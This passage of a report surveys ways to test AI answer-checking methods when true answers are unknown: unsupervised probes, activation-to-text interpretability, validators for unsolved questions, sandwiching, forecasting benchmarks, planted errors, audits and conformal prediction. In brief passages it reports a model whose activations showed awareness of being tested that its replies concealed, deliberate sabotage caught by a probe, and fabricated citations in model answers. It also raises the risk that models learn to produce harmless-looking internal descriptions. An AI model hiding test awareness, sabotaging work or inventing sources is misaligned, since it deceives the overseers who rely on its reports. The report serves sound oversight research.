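A useful method should also give middling scores to questions that have no right answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The political claims should score below the correct solutions and above the wrong ones.

They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from mathematics. If G is the variance of the mathematics scores, P is the variance of the political scores, and d is the difference between the two averages, the measure is

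relative confidence = ½G / (½G + ½P + ¼d²)

The table shows imaginary cases in which correct solutions score 2 and an equal number of wrong ones score −2, so G is 4.

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50% |
| All 4 | 33% |

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the political and mathematics scores had the same average, a figure below 60% would mean the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the mathematics ones. A confident score from one of these methods is therefore no evidence that the question has a definite answer.

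The methods failed for different reasons. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics, which resembles the last row of the table. According to Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapping came to mark all the politically liberal answers as correct. They concede that mixing school mathematics with politics is artificial, and that the obvious difference between the two kinds of text made CCS's failure more likely.

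### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve the results. They trained a single probe on both the CCS penalties and the labelled easy questions, so that the labels would steer it away from irrelevant features. They also combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least some of them tracked the truth, and weighted each probe either by its agreement with the others or by its success on the easy questions.

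Both approaches helped sometimes, but not reliably. Combinations of PCA probes followed accuracy rather than politics on the fact-checking statements, but failed to separate explicitness from toxicity in the news comments. A vote among probes has the same weakness as a vote among models, because most of them may share the same error.

An earlier remedy, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024), changes the step that subtracts averages. It first groups similar pairs of statements and then subtracts a separate average for each group, which should remove features such as a planted opinion. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the professor's answers and found no appreciable difference.

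These tests used small models that had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning, so stronger models might do better. But the tests were also easier than real use, because the researchers used known answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", and no model was trying to hide anything. Someone using these methods on unanswered questions would lack those labels and might not notice a failure.

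### Reading internal activity at the end of 2026

Newer tools turn activations into text instead of a single true-or-false score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward.

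Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its replies didn't mention this. They supported these findings with other methods. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, only for helping with reconstruction. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the model layer they come from. It also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions could teach it to produce them, which would repeat the problem with human approval.

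Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

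Anthropic made this change partly because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how a model reaches its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

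These tools are better suited to detecting whether a model is concealing something than whether it is right. For example, the probe in the earlier RLHF study led by Wen detected deliberate sabotage but was little use against other errors. If a model has learned a falsehood as fact, even an accurate reading of its activations would show that falsehood.

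## Testing a method when the true answers are unknown

The error rates in earlier sections came from questions whose answers the researchers knew. Even Canavan and colleagues, who tested methods designed to work without known answers, used known answers to score those methods. Anyone using a check on an open problem or a forecast has to estimate its error rates indirectly, and every way of doing so depends on an assumption that may be false.

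### Stand-in questions

Testers usually try the check on stand-in questions, whose answers they know but hide from it. If the check passes 6% of the wrong answers to those questions, the testers assume it will pass about 6% of the wrong answers to the real ones.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, did this for 500 questions that nobody had answered. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Simple rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had plenty of views and votes, and had no answers at all. Language models then discarded those that seemed vague, subjective or too easy, and people chose the final 500 from the 7,685 that remained. Science accounts for 395 of them, and the rest range from programming to the plots of half-remembered novels.

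To screen answers to these questions, Nie and colleagues built "validators", which combine many verdicts from model judges. Their main design has three stages:

1. Guess from the answer what the question was, and compare the guess with the real question.
2. Look for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. Judge whether the answer is correct and complete.

The validator repeats each stage three times, and an answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable.

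The stand-ins were 500 non-multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Five models each answered 100 of them, and about 65 of the 500 answers were right. The table shows results for five validators, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Validator | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple request | 91% | 89% | 1.0 |
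| o3, one simple request | 78% | 45% | 1.7 |
| o3, three stages, three verdicts each | 34% | 11% | 3.0 |
| o3, three stages, five verdicts each | 25% | 10% | 2.4 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must agree | 25% | 6% | 4.5 |

The last validator passed 16 of the 65 right answers and 24 of the 435 wrong ones, so a pass raised the chance that an answer was right from 13% to 40%. Requiring more verdicts from o3 made the validator stricter but less informative, because the change removed a larger share of the right answers that had been passing than of the wrong ones.

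Nie and colleagues built the validators on the idea that judging an answer is easier than finding one. In their tests, o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but gave correct verdicts on 65% of other models' answers. Those two percentages aren't comparable, because random guessing would get half the verdicts right. Most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have been correct more than 65% of the time. The odds multipliers are better evidence that some validators could tell right answers from wrong ones.

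Nie and colleagues also tested the validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that met the same standards but had accepted answers, and found a similar pattern. This supports using the exam as a stand-in, though the sample is small and every question in it had already been answered.

The best model, o3-pro, gave answers that passed the validator on 75 of the 500 unsolved questions (15%). Across all eight models, 144 questions had at least one passing answer. Experts and the people who had asked the questions reviewed answers to 91 of these and found that 10 questions had been answered correctly. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, and the validator had missed this.

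That is a success rate of 11%, far below the 40% that the strictest validator reached on the stand-ins. The validator may be worse at judging unsolved questions, or the models may have answered fewer of them correctly. If passing the validator still multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 3 to 4.5, a base rate of 3% to 4% would produce the 11%. We can't tell from the reviews which explanation is right. Wrong answers are also overrepresented in the reviews, because an error is easier to prove than correctness. The true success rate is 7% if none of the other 53 questions has a correct answer among those that passed, and 44% if all of them do.

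A small additional test did include answers the validator had rejected. Reviewers checked 100 answers to 25 of the questions and found only one correct. The validator had passed that answer and two wrong ones. One right answer is too few to estimate how often the validator rejects right answers.

GPT-5 later raised the record to 88 passes, according to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*. But by June 2026 the site still listed only 10 solved questions in total and no human-verified answers from GPT-5, perhaps only because nobody had reviewed its answers. Pass counts are also a poor way to rank models, because on the stand-ins four different models came first depending on the validator.

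*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, has the same difficulty. Four model judges assessed solutions to 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. They credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 15, 13, 9 and 9 of them, an average of 14%. The judge that credited it with 15 accepted at least six solutions that another judge did not accept as complete, so at least one judge was wrong about each of those. Even where all four agreed, they may have made the same mistake.

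### Choosing better stand-ins

Good stand-in questions resemble the real ones in subject and difficulty, and the model hasn't seen their answers. Recently solved problems come close. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) moved four problems that people or AI systems resolved in 2026 from its list of open problems to a test set with known answers. These problems were open when the collection began, but the first to be solved are probably easier than those that remain, and later models may have read the solutions. The known answers can also be wrong. *OpenFrontiers* dropped a problem after an audit contradicted the preprint that had supposedly solved it.

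First Proof uses unpublished problems, so AI systems can't answer them from memory until the problems are released. But the systems did best on problems that resembled published work, so a success rate measured on such problems may overstate how well the systems would do on more original ones.

An expert can also write similar questions with known answers and test the method on those. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) pairs 70 research-level mathematics problems with 122 solved variants, which keep the central idea but change the statement. If the method in a proposed solution gives wrong answers to the variants, it's probably faulty. Even if it gives right answers, it may still contain an error that affects only the original problem. Each set of problem, variants and solutions cost about $600, so this approach suits important questions better than ordinary ones.

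### Non-experts checked by experts

Sandwiching tests whether a method helps people judge answers in subjects they don't know well. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The tester picks a subject in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, hence the name. The participants use the method to answer questions with the model's help. Experts take no part until the end, when they mark the answers.

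Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using published answers in place of experts. Participants answered exam questions and timed questions about long texts. Those who could chat with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people working without it.

Khan and colleagues ran similar debates, but they created the gap in knowledge by hiding a story from the judges. Methods such as verified quotations can help a judge who is missing one text, but they may do much less for a manager who is reading a legal opinion without years of legal training.

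Sandwiching also depends on the final marks being right. In Google DeepMind's trial on Erdős problems, most of the first human graders were not specialists in the relevant areas. They cut the candidates to 27, which specialists then examined. Feng and colleagues report that at one point they counted as many as nine new solutions found by the AI alone, but that the count fell to five as experts compared the solutions with the literature and with what Erdős had meant to ask. A study that stopped after the first round of grading would have overstated the system's success.

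Sandwiching is only an analogy for questions beyond every expert. A method that helps students reach professors' conclusions may not help professors judge a system that knows more than they do, because professors may also make the mistakes the system still makes.

### Answers that arrive later

A tester can try the method on forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, so the model can't have memorised the outcomes. The tester records the model's probabilities, waits until the outcomes are known and calculates a Brier score to measure how accurate the probabilities were.

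By this measure, the best AI systems have caught up with skilled people. In July 2026, ForecastBench reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, they had led by 20 points.

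Systems with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18, but Astra's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average and Opus's by about 11 (calibration errors of 0.058 and 0.110).

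Good results overall can hide failures on particular questions. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average Brier score, both with and without search, was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Forecasts about health scored best, while those about culture and weather scored slightly worse than a constant 50%. All the published forecasts of one film's opening takings were too high, and searching for evidence led the models to the same mistake.

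Some models underestimate the chance of particular kinds of event. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked several models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223 (lower is better), worse than the 0.193 from forecasting the base rate for every trial. Adjusting its percentages to fit known outcomes improved the score to 0.148.

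Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers ask models about past events instead and try to hide what happened. This method, called backtesting, overstates a model's skill if the outcome leaks through its training or searches. Wang and colleagues had a model screen web pages by date, and it withheld 16% of them. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 that appeared to disclose later information but had passed the normal review.

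Leakage can be hard to rule out even without web access. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models without search on questions from the betting site Polymarket. It treated questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to all four, although its own table lists later training cutoffs for three of them. Even with that possible advantage, the models scored 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), only slightly better than the base rate's score of about 0.216. Scores varied more by topic than by model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics but 0.205 on sports, so a tester who used only geopolitical questions would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on sports.

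Live events avoid leakage, but they don't necessarily provide many independent tests. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on 104 football matches played after their training. The models picked the same favourite in 92% of matches, so they were mostly right and wrong about the same ones. None had a better Brier score than the betting market.

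A good record on ordinary forecasts may not extend to other kinds. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that in tests about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. No one can observe what would have happened under the other election result. Researchers are therefore testing causal forecasts on the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the difference. Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. In summer 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and it did so in September. Well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes see an event they gave a 5% chance happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

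### Planted errors

A tester can also take answers known to be right, insert errors and count how many the check catches. The tester should mix in unaltered answers, because a check that rejects everything would catch every inserted error.

If reviewers catch planted and natural errors at the same rate, that rate can also be used to estimate how many natural errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors in a long report, along with 8 natural ones. At a catch rate of 80%, the report had about 10 natural errors, so about two remain. But if reviewers catch only 40% of natural errors, it had about 20, and about 12 remain.

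Natural errors may well be harder to catch than planted ones. A planted error often contradicts the text around it, because the author wrote that text to fit the correct version. When a model makes a mistake on its own, the later steps usually build on it, so the answer stays consistent. Testers also plant the errors they can think of, which may not be the ones models make. A method that catches deliberate sabotage can be of little use against a model's own mistakes, as Wen and colleagues found with their probe.

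If a check misses planted errors, that is therefore strong evidence against it, but catching them is only weak evidence that it works. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by testing OSVerify on mistakes that models had made themselves and experts had labeled.

### Auditing a random sample

If an expert can judge a few of the real answers, the tester doesn't need stand-ins. Suppose a check has passed 1,000 answers, and an expert examines 30 of them chosen at random and finds no errors. The error rate among all 1,000 could still be close to 10%.

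If a fraction e of the answers are wrong, the chance that 30 random answers are all right is (1 − e)³⁰. That chance is 5% when the error rate is 9.5%, and lower when the error rate is higher. So if all 30 answers are right, the upper limit on the error rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence. For a sample without errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

| Answers audited | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
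|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

These limits assume that the expert recognises every error. If the expert notices only 80% of them, the limit after finding no errors in 30 answers rises from 9.5% to about 12%. The answers must also be a random sample, and those reviewed for UQ were not.

Auditing the answers that passed a check shows how often passed answers are correct. To find out how many correct answers the check rejects, the expert has to audit rejected answers too. In the Erdős trial, for example, if an expert had read a random 60 of the 488 rejected responses and found none correct, the upper limit on the share of rejected responses that were correct would have been about 5%, or 24 of the 488. The verifier had passed 63 technically correct solutions, so it would have rejected at most about 28% of the correct ones (24 of 87).

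### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled questions to give a guarantee about new ones. Instead of a single answer, it produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). For multiple-choice questions, one version has three steps:

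1. Put 99 questions with known answers to the model and record the probability it gives to each right answer.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 15%.
3. For each new question, keep every option to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives four options 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source as the 99 labelled ones. If it does, and all 100 questions are ranked by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, the new question is equally likely to take any place. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, where the right answer's probability is at or above the cutoff. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

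The method needs at least 9 labelled questions for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. It works better with more, because the guarantee is an average over all the labelled sets the tester might have drawn, and the true figure varies from set to set. For a 90% guarantee, the true figure is typically off by about 3 percentage points with 99 questions and about 1 point with 1,000.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. If nine in ten questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 94% of the time, a 90% guarantee holds even if the sets for the hard questions contain it only 54% of the time. Open-ended questions also require the tester to list candidate answers, and no cutoff can include a right answer that isn't on the list.

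When the new questions are harder than the labelled ones, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the model assigns the right option a probability below the 15% cutoff on four in ten of the harder questions. The sets then contain the right answer only 60% of the time, and they may be no larger than before. Statisticians can correct for some differences by giving more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones, but no such labelled questions exist for problems that nobody can solve.

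### How a calibrated 90% becomes 60%

Ordinary confidence percentages can fail in the same way. A hypothetical model states 90% confidence whenever a question seems to fit a standard method. It is always right when the method works, but it fails to detect complications that defeat the method, and on questions containing them it is right only 20% of the time. The table shows 200 answers from each of these two sets of questions, all given at 90% confidence.

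| | Labelled questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Method works | 175 answers, 175 right | 100 answers, 100 right |
| Method fails | 25 answers, 5 right | 100 answers, 20 right |
| All | 180 of 200 right (90%) | 120 of 200 right (60%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the labelled questions. On the harder ones, its stated confidence is the same, but the chance that an answer is right falls from 90% to 60%. The answers look no different, and repeating the questions won't help if the model uses the same method every time.

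A small audit can detect such a large drop. Suppose an expert grades 20 randomly chosen answers to the harder questions and treats five or more errors as a warning. If the true success rate is 60%, the warning appears 95% of the time. If it's still 90%, a false alarm occurs only 4% of the time.

If no expert can mark the hardest questions, the tester can look for a trend on easier ones. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The puzzles get harder as the number of people grows. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, solved 62% of puzzles with two or three people, 31% with four or five, and 10% with six to eight. A tester could also record the model's confidence at each level. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 90%, 80% and then 70% of the time as puzzles get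 harder, the tester should expect such answers to be right less than 70% of the time on even harder puzzles. A steady 90% would be more encouraging, but calibration could still fail just beyond the hardest level tested.
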